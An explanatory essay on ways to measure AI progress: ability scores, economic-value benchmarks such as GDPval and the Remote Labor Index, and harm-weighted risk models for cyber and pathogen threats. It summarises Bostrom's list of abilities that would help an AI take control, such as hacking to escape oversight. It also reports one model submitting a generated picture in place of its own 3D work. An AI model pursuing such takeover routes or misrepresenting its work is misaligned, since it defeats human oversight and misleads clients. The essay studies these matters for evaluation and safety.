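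| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, across senses 2 | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording or design 3 | 0% | 0% |
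| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding false statements 4 | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, music 1 | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Ten simple tasks at 1 each | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

("Theory of mind" is the ability to work out what other people know or believe, and "adaptation" is the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback.)

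Unlike the scores in Legg and Hutter's formula, many of these points depend on passing a threshold. To earn the two points for commonsense, a system must score above 85% on questions about everyday physical situations and above 80% on simple moral judgements. There is no partial credit, so a system that scores 84% on the physical questions earns no more than one that scores 20%.

Most of the science thresholds are grades on American Advanced Placement exams, which secondary-school students take for university credit. The top grade of 5 in chemistry or biology is enough for one point, as is a 5 on both of the specified physics exams. Only two points are available, so a system proficient in two of the three sciences gets both, and proficiency in the third adds nothing. The thresholds also cap the score in each domain. GPT-5 has all ten points for mathematics, so a system much better at mathematics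 would get the same score there.

The score comes from manual testing rather than an automatic benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, give examples, and sometimes name datasets, and anyone can then test a system with the best materials available. They usually treat a good result on a named dataset as necessary but not sufficient, since a system can do well on a dataset without being able to do the task in general. They also recommend rephrasing questions or using similar ones, because developers sometimes train their models on material close to the tests. These practices make the score harder to game than a fixed set of questions but also harder to reproduce, and the authors accept that different people may give the same system different scores.

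### The zero for memory

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. Example tasks include naming a person the system met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard that came up earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this lack of memory perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI as they define it, because the system has to relearn the context in every interaction.

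Users of these models had worked around the problem by putting a great deal of text into the model's *context window*, the material it can take into account at one time, and by letting it search documents for facts it did not reliably recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts require a lot of computation and do not scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience, and that search cannot replace a memory that changes with experience. Their tests measure each ability separately so that a strength in one cannot hide a weakness in another.

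This is a good reason to report the scores separately, but it sits awkwardly with adding them up. The authors compare the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. In a sum, however, a system can lose all ten points for memory storage and still reach 90%. They admit that such a system would suffer from a kind of amnesia and that the total could be misleading, and they recommend publishing the full profile alongside it. (Other researchers have proposed totals that penalise uneven profiles.)

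GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Mathematics and reasoning accounted for 13 of those points. Another 12 came from images, sound or combinations of the two, mainly because the version of GPT-4 tested could not process either. So much of the total gain came from new kinds of input and output.

In August 2026, ten months after the definition was published, its website still listed only these two models. The 57% is a score for a model from August 2025, so it is not a good estimate of what systems can do in late 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues predicted in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Without new scores, it is hard to say how far systems still are from 100%.

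### What comes from CHC theory and what does not

Most of the list comes from CHC theory. Reading and writing, for instance, closely matches one of its broad abilities, and many of the smaller items match narrow ones. But Hendrycks and colleagues drew their general knowledge domain from two broad abilities that are separate in CHC theory, comprehension-knowledge and domain-specific knowledge. They also added tasks with machines in mind, such as generating short videos and speaking in a synthesised voice that does not sound robotic.

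The authors chose equal weights themselves, to "prioritize breadth", and they say that other weights could be reasonable. The effect of equal weights depends on where one draws the boundaries between domains. Memory takes up three of the ten domains, so it counts for 30% of the total, while reasoning counts for 10%. If the authors had treated memory as one domain, or split reasoning into three, equal weights would have produced a different balance. Within the domains, too, factor analysis doesn't imply that induction should be worth four points and planning one, or that a natural-sounding voice should count for more than planning.

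They also left out motor skills and touch, because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". This aim is reasonable, but they apply it inconsistently. A system that cannot process sound loses all ten points for auditory processing and some of the points for working memory, however well it reasons. CHC theory doesn't explain why they treat hearing differently from touch and movement, since it has included all three among its broad abilities, at least tentatively.

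The pass mark was also a choice. "Well-educated adult" suggests someone with a degree, but the paper uses 100% to represent a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the test. A grade of 5 on an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student in roughly the top fifth of those who take it. Many graduates would struggle to reach that standard in two sciences, two social sciences and two kinds of history, and to pass the calculus questions as well. A system could therefore score well below 100% and still match many well-educated adults in most domains.

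So the empirical support is strongest for the general range of abilities in the score, and much weaker for the numbers 27 and 57. This weakness matters less for the zero in memory storage, which would be zero under any weighting. Whether the tests measure the same abilities in machines as in people is a separate question.

### Why breadth and not economic value

Some companies and researchers define AGI by the money it would earn or the work it could do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining it as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. They object that a narrow technology can be extremely valuable. The iPhone, for example, has generated billions of dollars but is not generally intelligent.

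The objection works against profit as a definition, but it has less force against a definition based on the range of jobs a system can do, since an iPhone cannot do many jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues treat job range as part of a separate concept, "Replacement AI", which performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They expect some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI and others after it, and they want separate names for them.

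The score measures the abilities that people use to learn jobs such as surgeon, tax lawyer or electrician. It does not require a machine to combine the expertise of all educated people, since no well-educated adult does so. This gives ability tests a distinct subject, but their proponents do not claim that the score predicts automation. An employer or a government that wants to know about jobs will need other evidence.

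### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a related framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. It also has ten headings, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habitual response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these.

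Shane Legg, who co-wrote the paper, had proposed universal intelligence with Hutter almost twenty years earlier. He may still hold the earlier view. Υ defines intelligence in general, while the new framework is a practical way to compare AI systems with people, so a researcher can consistently want both.

Burnell and colleagues draw on a wider range of research than CHC theory does, including experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they do not count mathematics or reading and writing as faculties, although the abilities behind them appear under other headings. Planning and theory of mind, worth three points out of a hundred in the AGI score, belong to two full faculties here. Burnell and colleagues also leave out speed, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they recommend measuring it separately. Two groups that both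 started from research on human cognition have thus produced quite different lists, which suggests that the research limits the range of sensible lists but leaves room for more than one.

Burnell and colleagues propose three steps. Evaluators first test a system on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper-secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. This would provide the solid comparisons with human performance that Burnell and colleagues find lacking in existing benchmarks, such as the AGI score.

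They describe different kinds of profile instead of combining the ten percentages into a total, so they need no weights between faculties, though they still have to combine many tasks into one score within each faculty. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. They write that a system above the median on all ten can match at least half of the people in the sample. One at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone.

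The claim about matching half the sample is true of each faculty separately but not of all ten together. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only about one person in eleven would score below the median on all ten. A system just above the median on every faculty would therefore outperform only about one person in eleven on all of them. The claim about the 99th percentile is safer. At most 1% of people can beat such a system on any one faculty, so at most 10% can beat it on at least one of the ten.

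The two groups also disagree about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off search for their commonsense questions to test what the system itself can do. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts work and users get the whole system. They acknowledge that if a system can look up historical events, a test of its memory for them becomes a test of its ability to search. They leave the decision to the designers of each test, but insist that the people in the comparison group have the same tools as the machine.

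The profiles they published describe hypothetical systems, so the framework has not yet produced results for any real one. They found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they concede that researchers still need to show how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, to build the evaluations.

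## The case for economically valuable work

An evaluator can test a machine on the work people do, rather than on the abilities behind that work. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI along these lines, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The Charter's definition depends on how work is weighted, because "most" could refer to occupations, hours or money, and the Charter doesn't specify which. An hour of a surgeon's work counts the same as an hour of a cashier's if we weight by hours, but perhaps ten times as much if we weight by pay. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in 2026 give AGI less prominence, so OpenAI may not return to the question.

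### The employment test

The idea is older than OpenAI. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an *employment test*. He argued that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things people do, including their jobs. In his lecture slides, he puts this test next to Turing's and then lists occupations including convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer.

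*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, compares several tests of this kind. In one, a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and in another it has to earn a university degree. MIRI considers the employment test more demanding than the degree test.

The Charter's standard for each job is higher than Nilsson's, since a system has to outperform people, not just do the job. But the standard covers only "most" of the work, so a system could meet it while failing at a large minority of jobs.

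### Why paid work

The best argument for weighting tasks by economic value is that the weights come from what millions of people pay for, rather than from a researcher's opinion about which tasks matter. People who pay for work give up something else they could have bought, so their payments are better evidence of what they want done than a committee's judgement would be. Anyone can also recalculate the weights from government data. In the US, the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and wages for more than 800 occupations, and the Department of Labor's O\*NET database lists the tasks that make up each one.

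A test of real work also needs less interpretation than a test of ability. PERI's success at Block Design was little evidence of how it would do on any other task. If a system prepares a large random sample of tax returns as well as accountants do, we can expect it to do as well on the next one, regardless of its working memory.

The result is also relevant to jobs and economic growth. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) point out in *GDPval* that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so adoption or growth figures show a technology's effects late. A test of what AI systems can do could give earlier warning of those effects.

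Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, add an argument about new jobs. Electronic calculators replaced the people who did sums for a living, but could not do the jobs those people moved on to. A system that automated all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have the general skills to learn new work too. This is plausible, but it depends mostly on the condition about overfitting. Engineers could in principle build a separate program for every existing job, much like Besold's switch, and that collection, like the calculator, would be unable to do a new job when one appeared.

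### Building the weights

A simple version multiplies two shares:

weight of a task = (occupation's share of all wages) × (task's share of the occupation's work)

Suppose an economy consists of 100,000 accountants earning $80,000 a year and 300,000 receptionists earning $40,000. The accountants earn $8 billion in total and the receptionists $12 billion, so accounting gets 40% of the weight. If everyone worked the same hours, weighting by hours instead would give it 25%. Under the earnings weighting, if checking accounts makes up 30% of an accountant's work, that task gets 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%.

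The second share is harder to find, because official statistics rarely record how long each task takes. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate it from O\*NET's ratings of each task's frequency, importance and relevance to the occupation. They divide each rating by its maximum and average the results. A task with a frequency of 3.5 out of 7, an importance of 4 out of 5 and a relevance of 80 out of 100 gets (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.7. If the scores of all the occupation's tasks add up to 14, this one makes up 5% of the job. These shares mix time with importance, so a rare but vital task can get a larger share of the job than its share of working time.

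An evaluator then has to sample tasks from the list, turn each into something a machine can attempt, and have professionals grade the results. Two benchmarks from 2025 do this in different ways.

### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval, named after gross domestic product. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if tasks that an AI model had classified as digital made up at least 60% of its work, by the shares above. People in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

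Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work, 30 for each occupation. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price list and make sure it meets World Health Organization standards. Other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from an AI system and a human expert, and chose the better one or called it a tie. They graded 220 of the tasks, and a comparison took over an hour on average. In the first results, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the time.

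GDPval's score does not appear to weight tasks by their contribution to GDP, despite the name. Patwardhan and colleagues use wages to choose the occupations, but do not describe weighting the win rate by wages. The graded set has five tasks per occupation, so a plain average counts every occupation equally, however many people work in it. The graded tasks cover only 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O\*NET lists for these occupations, or about 14%.

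A win rate is also a poor guide to how much money a system would save. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts, who took 404 minutes on average. But someone has to check its work, which took 109 minutes, and redo the task if the work isn't good enough. GPT-5's output beat the expert's 39% of the time, so Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the expert has to start again in the other 61% of cases. The average total is then roughly 360 minutes (about 4 for the model, 109 for the check and 246 for the redoing), which is only 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone. This estimate is harsh, because it assumes that the expert redoes even the tasks on which the model tied. It also leaves out the harm from disastrous mistakes. Other experts who reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost rated about 3% of its failures as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit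 fraud.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, used real jobs as tasks instead of writing new ones. (Dan Hendrycks, the first author of the AGI score, is a senior author here too.) They hired 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for short contracts, and bought samples of their past work. After adding some projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects, worth about $144,000 in total. Each includes a client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the work a professional delivered.

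Three human evaluators judge whether the AI system's work meets the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects on which a majority say yes. At launch, the best system, an agent called Manus, automated 2.5% of projects. Many failures were basic, such as delivering an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

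The automation rate counts a $50 logo the same as a $5,000 animation. Mazeika and colleagues also report *dollars earned*, which weights each completed project by its price. Manus earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the total. Weighting by price reversed the order of Grok 4 and GPT-5. Grok 4 completed more projects (2.1% against 1.7%), but GPT-5 earned more ($1,180 against $858). Those percentages are only about five projects and four, so the reversal is very weak evidence about the two models, but it shows how easily prices can change a ranking.

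By July 2026, scores had risen well above the previous best of 4.2%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Part of the improvement may come from a better set-up. The systems now get up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticises the work until it approves the result or the budget is spent. The set-up explains less of the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 because both had these advantages, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50.

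The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models well, but its scores of 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Opus 4.8 were more than twice those from the human evaluators. In one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI systems still do badly.

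### Why the two scores differ

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared the two benchmarks in February 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score on GDPval.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by professionals in 44 occupations | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, design, audio |
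| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Average value | About $390 | About $630 |
| Best score at launch (2025) | 48% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

A third benchmark in their comparison, APEX-Agents, covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and its top score was 30%. In the same month, three tests of "economically valuable" work suggested that AI systems could do most of it, some of it or almost none. The GDPval figure is probably too low now, because OpenAI has since released stronger models. In September 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra* claimed the state of the art in professional work.

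Brand and Burnham attribute the low scores on the Remote Labor Index to its longer projects and to AI systems' weakness at visual and other multimedia work. The weakness at multimedia work looks like the better explanation. Win rates on GDPval fall as tasks get longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index. Systems sometimes finished work in minutes that would take a person hours, such as digital art, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

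The choice of projects also lowers the score. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories, partly because AI systems could already do many of those projects and including them "would not provide much information". The automation rate is therefore not an estimate of how much freelance work AI can do, although the exclusion makes sense for a test meant to track progress. If writing made up 20% of the market, and Fable 5 could do 80% of the writing and 15.8% of everything else, its overall rate would be about 29%.

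Neither benchmark covers work that requires talking to clients or colleagues, and both give the system a clear brief with everything it needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even a system with a perfect score would change jobs more than it replaced them, with people spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, notes that new technology often transforms a whole process rather than simply taking over what a person did, so a comparison with human abilities may not predict replacement at all. If he is right, these benchmarks are less closely linked to jobs and growth than their proponents assume.

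### What payments leave out

Some of the gaps in these benchmarks are practical. Both exclude physical work, although roofers and cleaners also earn wages and Nilsson's list included similar jobs. American workers earn more than $10 trillion a year, so the occupations in GDPval account for less than a third of US wages. A system could get a perfect score on GDPval and still not meet the Charter's threshold of "most" economically valuable work, if value is measured by wages. Better robots and a larger budget could fill this gap without any change to the weighting.

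A weighting based on payments gives unpaid work zero weight by design. Childcare, for example, gains weight when a nursery worker does it but not when a grandparent does. Economists have long noted the same oddity in national income, which falls if a man marries his housekeeper and stops paying her. Statisticians could estimate a wage for unpaid hours, but the weights would then depend partly on their choice of wage, and using market prices was supposed to avoid that kind of judgement.

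Weighting tasks by wages gives public goods some weight, but often too little. For example, the wages of researchers who develop a vaccine don't reflect most of its benefit, which goes to people who never paid for it. Wage weights also give little weight to AI research because it is a small occupation, even though its automation is a major safety concern.

Payments depend on how much money people have as well as on how much they want something. If a tax adviser charges $400 an hour and a home carer $20, a dollar weighting counts one hour of tax advice as much as 20 hours of care, even if the adviser's clients pay more only because they are richer. A dollar weighting that combined the two benchmarks would likewise count an hour of GDPval's office work more than twice as much as an hour of the freelance projects, because GDPval's tasks are worth more per hour. Weighting tasks by hours would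 treat everyone's time equally, but some tasks take a long time and matter very little to anyone.

GDPval's weights also reflect the US economy, so a task that occupies millions of people elsewhere but few in the United States is unlikely to appear in it.

### When prices react to AI

The objections so far would apply even if prices never changed. AI can also change the price of the work it does, which changes the weights.

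Suppose people spend $100 on each of two tasks, and a system scores 100% on the first and 20% on the second. The weights are equal, so its overall score is 60%. Automation then cuts the price of the first task by 90%, and people buy the same amount of it as before. They now spend $10 on the first task and $100 on the second, so the first task's share falls to 10/110, or about 9%. The overall score becomes

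0.09 × 100% + 0.91 × 20% ≈ 27%.

The system has not changed, but its score has fallen by more than half because it did the first task so well that the task became cheap. If the price kept falling, the score would approach 20%, which is its score on the work it does badly.

The same thing can happen to a threshold. Suppose a system outperforms people at work worth $60 out of every $100. If the Charter's "most" refers to money, this system is AGI. If wide use of the system then lowers the price of that work by 90%, the work is worth $6 out of $46, or 13%, and the system no longer qualifies.

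How far this happens depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. In the two-task example, if they bought ten times as much of the first task, they would still spend $100 on it and the score would stay at 60%. Upwork's figures suggest that volume can move either way. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year while the average income from each fell by 13%. Total spending on them therefore rose by about 65%, and so would their weight. But the article also reports that postings for writing projects fell by 32% in 2025, and explains that many clients now do small jobs themselves with tools like ChatGPT instead of paying a freelancer. If the volume of the first task also fell by 32% for the same reason, the system's score would drop to about 25%, even though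 the work was still being done.

AI may also raise the price of work that complements it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets. These figures come from a single marketplace, and other things affected demand in the same period, so they cannot be used to estimate how the weights would change across a whole economy. They do give reason to doubt the assumption that the volume of work stays constant, since it could rise or fall.

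### Freezing the weights

The obvious reply is to fix the weights at a base year, as statisticians do when they track the price of the same basket of goods. With weights from before the price fell, the system in the example would score 60% every year until its abilities changed.

The Remote Labor Index has a similar measure called *autoflation*, the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing all the projects, using the cheapest acceptable method for each. Suppose a bundle contains two projects at $100 each, and a system completes one for $10 and fails at the other. The cost falls from $200 to $110, so autoflation is 45%. Under this measure, a fall in price counts as progress instead of reducing the project's weight. However, the formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts. This hardly mattered at launch, when an attempt cost $2.34 on average, but it could matter a great deal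 with a budget of $150 per attempt, because half of the projects cost $200 or less.

Frozen weights grow out of date. In 1900 about two in five American workers worked on farms, so with weights from that year, tractors and combine harvesters would score fairly well, and the ability to write software would add nothing to a system's score. Someone has to choose the base year, and an early one gives more weight to work that machines have since taken over. Frozen weights suit someone who wants to know whether a system has improved. An employer who wants to know how much of today's paid work it can do needs current weights, and for that purpose 27% is the right answer.

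Statisticians often compromise by updating the weights every year, measuring each year's change with a single set of weights, and adding up the changes. This removes the false drop in the example, because an unchanged system shows no change under either set of weights. But the total is no longer a share of anything and can exceed 100%. If the system later improves from 20% to 100% on the second task, which now has 91% of the weight, its total rises by about 73 points, from 60% to 133%.

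## The case for weighting tasks by the harm they enable

Weighting tasks by wages leaves out those that no lawful employer pays for, such as making a nerve agent. For someone deciding whether an AI system is safe to release, those tasks may matter most. A *risk weighting* weights each task by how much success at it adds to expected harm, however rare, unpaid or complex the task is. It measures danger rather than intelligence, so a system that is mediocre at most things can still get a high score.

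An early version of the idea appears in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks which abilities would help an AI system take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, lists six: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom chose them for what they would let the system do. Hacking, for instance, could get it money and hardware and help it escape human control. Even economic productivity is included because money could pay for a takeover.

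The list has no numerical weights, and fixed ones would be hard to choose because how much one ability adds to the danger depends on which others the system has. The reading group's notes suggest that a system's ability to improve its own intelligence may be the most important, but that a system without it could use money and ordinary persuasion to get human researchers to do the work.

### The formula

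A *threat model* is a stated path from an AI system's capability to a specified harm. For each threat model,

added harm = probability of an attempt × rise in the chance of success due to the AI × harm if the attempt succeeds.

The system's total is the sum of the results. If there are many attempts a year, the expected number of attempts replaces the probability.

Suppose criminals attempt one kind of ransomware attack 200 times a year, locking victims' files and demanding payment. An AI system raises their chance of success from 5% to 8%, and each success costs $1 million. The expected added harm is 200 × 0.03 × $1 million, or $6 million a year. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that someone tries to release an engineered pathogen. The system raises the chance of success from 1% to 11%, and a release would do $100 billion of damage. The expected added harm is 0.01 × 0.10 × $100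 billion, or $100 million a year. Weighted by added harm, the pathogen task counts for almost 17 times as much as the ransomware task, although people attempt it far less often.

This simple version assumes that AI doesn't change the number of attempts. If AI also drew in more criminals and attempts rose from 200 to 300, successful attacks would go from 10 to 24 a year, and the added harm would be $14 million instead of $6 million. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate four quantities with and without AI: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Multiplying the four gives the expected harm in each case, and the difference is the harm AI adds.

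Weighting tasks by harm also requires a unit of harm. The group's work on cyber attacks uses dollars, even for attacks on infrastructure that could kill people. A dollar measure counts an attack on a wealthy company for more than a similar attack on a poor clinic, so it has some of the same faults as weighting by wages.

### Why an average can mislead

Most serious attacks take several steps, and failure at any one usually ends the attempt. Suppose that with one system's help, an attacker gets through four necessary steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. With a second system, the probability is 0.7 at every step. If the steps are independent, the attacker completes all four about 7% of the time with the first system (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) and 24% of the time with the second. A benchmark that averaged the four scores would rate the systems as equally dangerous, because both average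 0.7.

Most of the weight should go to the step where the attacker is most likely to fail. Raising the first system's weak step from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the chance of success, to almost 15%, while raising one of its strong steps from 0.9 to 1.0 increases it only to about 8%. At the system's current level, the weak step should therefore get nine times the weight of any other. The right weights change as the system improves at that step, so no fixed set of weights can represent a chain of steps.

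When an attacker has alternative routes, the average success rate understates the attacker's chance of getting in. If phishing emails work with probability 0.4, a software flaw works with probability 0.3, and the attacker can try both independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58%. The average is only 35%.

The steps are probably not independent. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that a model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Suppose that conditions suit the second system half the time, and that each step succeeds with probability 0.95 when they do and 0.45 when they don't. Each step still succeeds 70% of the time overall, but all four succeed together about 43% of the time, not the 24% that independence would imply. The remedy is to ask for the chance of each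 step *given* success at the earlier ones. In this example, that chance is 70% for the first step and 79% for the second, and multiplying all four conditional chances gives the correct 43%.

### Building a threat model

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine threat models for cyber attacks, each specifying an attacker, a target and a method. Standard lists of these allow 560 combinations, and the researchers kept those that were realistic, common in the past and likely to become more harmful with AI. The resulting models range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Because the researchers chose attacks in which they expected AI to help, the results cannot show how often AI helps attackers in general.

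The researchers next split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts attackers' tactics into 14 groups, such as getting into a network and moving between its machines. They included a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack. Finer steps are easier to match with tests, but a detailed list can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall estimate.

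For each step, the researchers then estimated how often attackers succeed without AI, using past incidents and an expert reviewer. To test the review process, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is some evidence that the reviewer was paying attention, but weak evidence that the other nine probabilities were right.

These baselines show which steps now stop people. If attackers already get through a step at least 85% of the time, the researchers don't estimate AI's effect on it, since even perfect help would raise the success rate by less than a fifth. Rodriguez and colleagues, whose work Murray and colleagues describe, instead call a step a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the resources an attack needs, and they measure how much AI reduces that amount. A step that nearly always works but takes months is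 a bottleneck only under the second method. If AI shortened that step to a day, though, the first method could still capture the change as more attempts per attacker.

Finally, the evaluator needs tasks that test the important steps. Out of more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks, the researchers kept two: Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. Many of the others consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on an AI grader. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to trick people, which is central to phishing, so the evaluator has to infer it from skill at hacking. This is a serious gap, because the quality of a risk weighting depends on how well its tasks match the steps they represent.

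### Asking experts for probabilities

A benchmark score doesn't directly give a criminal's chance of success, so researchers ask experts to estimate that chance from the score. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a small trial of this method in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They asked experts about the step in which a cybercrime group attacking a large American company develops and deploys malware. The experts were told to assume a 25% chance of success without AI, and they estimated how that chance would change if the group had an AI model that could solve a particular Cybench task but none harder. Each expert made an estimate alone, discussed it in one of two discussion groups, and then revised it.

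The revised estimates of the five experts who gave a figure for every task were as follows.

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
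| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

The study concluded that models at the time raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%.

The groups disagreed mainly about what the puzzles show. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from a model that could solve such hard problems. Group B thought that the puzzles were isolated exercises, while real malware development involves many connected problems. Discussion reduced disagreement within each group but not between them, because the groups met separately. For the hardest task, the average of the five estimates is 58%, more than ten points from each of them. The rise from the 25% baseline is 13 points in Group B and 45 to 50 in Group A, so the weight of this step is at least three times as large if Group A is right.

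The table also shows that a harder task doesn't always deserve more weight. Unbreakable took the fastest human team about three times as long as Network Tools, but nobody in Group A gave it a higher estimate, and two gave it a lower one. One of them thought it was more tedious than creative.

This was a pilot with few experts, who had only 15 minutes per task. Some of them felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty nudged their estimates upwards. The later work on nine attacks gave experts more time. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine experts each made 50 estimates to assess the effect of AI, and gave a lowest and highest plausible value for each estimate. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 1.

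There wasn't time to get estimates from human experts for all nine attacks, so for the others Murray and colleagues used an AI model playing five cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, where both sets of estimates were available, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors together compounds such differences, and the human experts' figure for the rise in total risk could be more than ten times as high. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI models to judge the danger of AI models is circular, and that more capable models might bias their answers.

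With the best AI models of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. But Murray and colleagues think this is partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which pulled the averages down.

They also calculated each factor's share of each change. If the number of attackers doubles and the chance of success quadruples, harm rises eightfold. That is three doublings, one from the number of attackers and two from the chance of success, so their shares are one-third and two-thirds. No factor was the most important in every scenario. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which is sensible given the spread. The models they studied are also now a year old.

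### Capability thresholds

A regulator with a trustworthy estimate of harm could set a limit on it, as aviation authorities do when they require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If the limit for the pathogen threat were $40 million a year, safeguards would have to prevent at least 60% of the $100 million in annual harm that the system adds.

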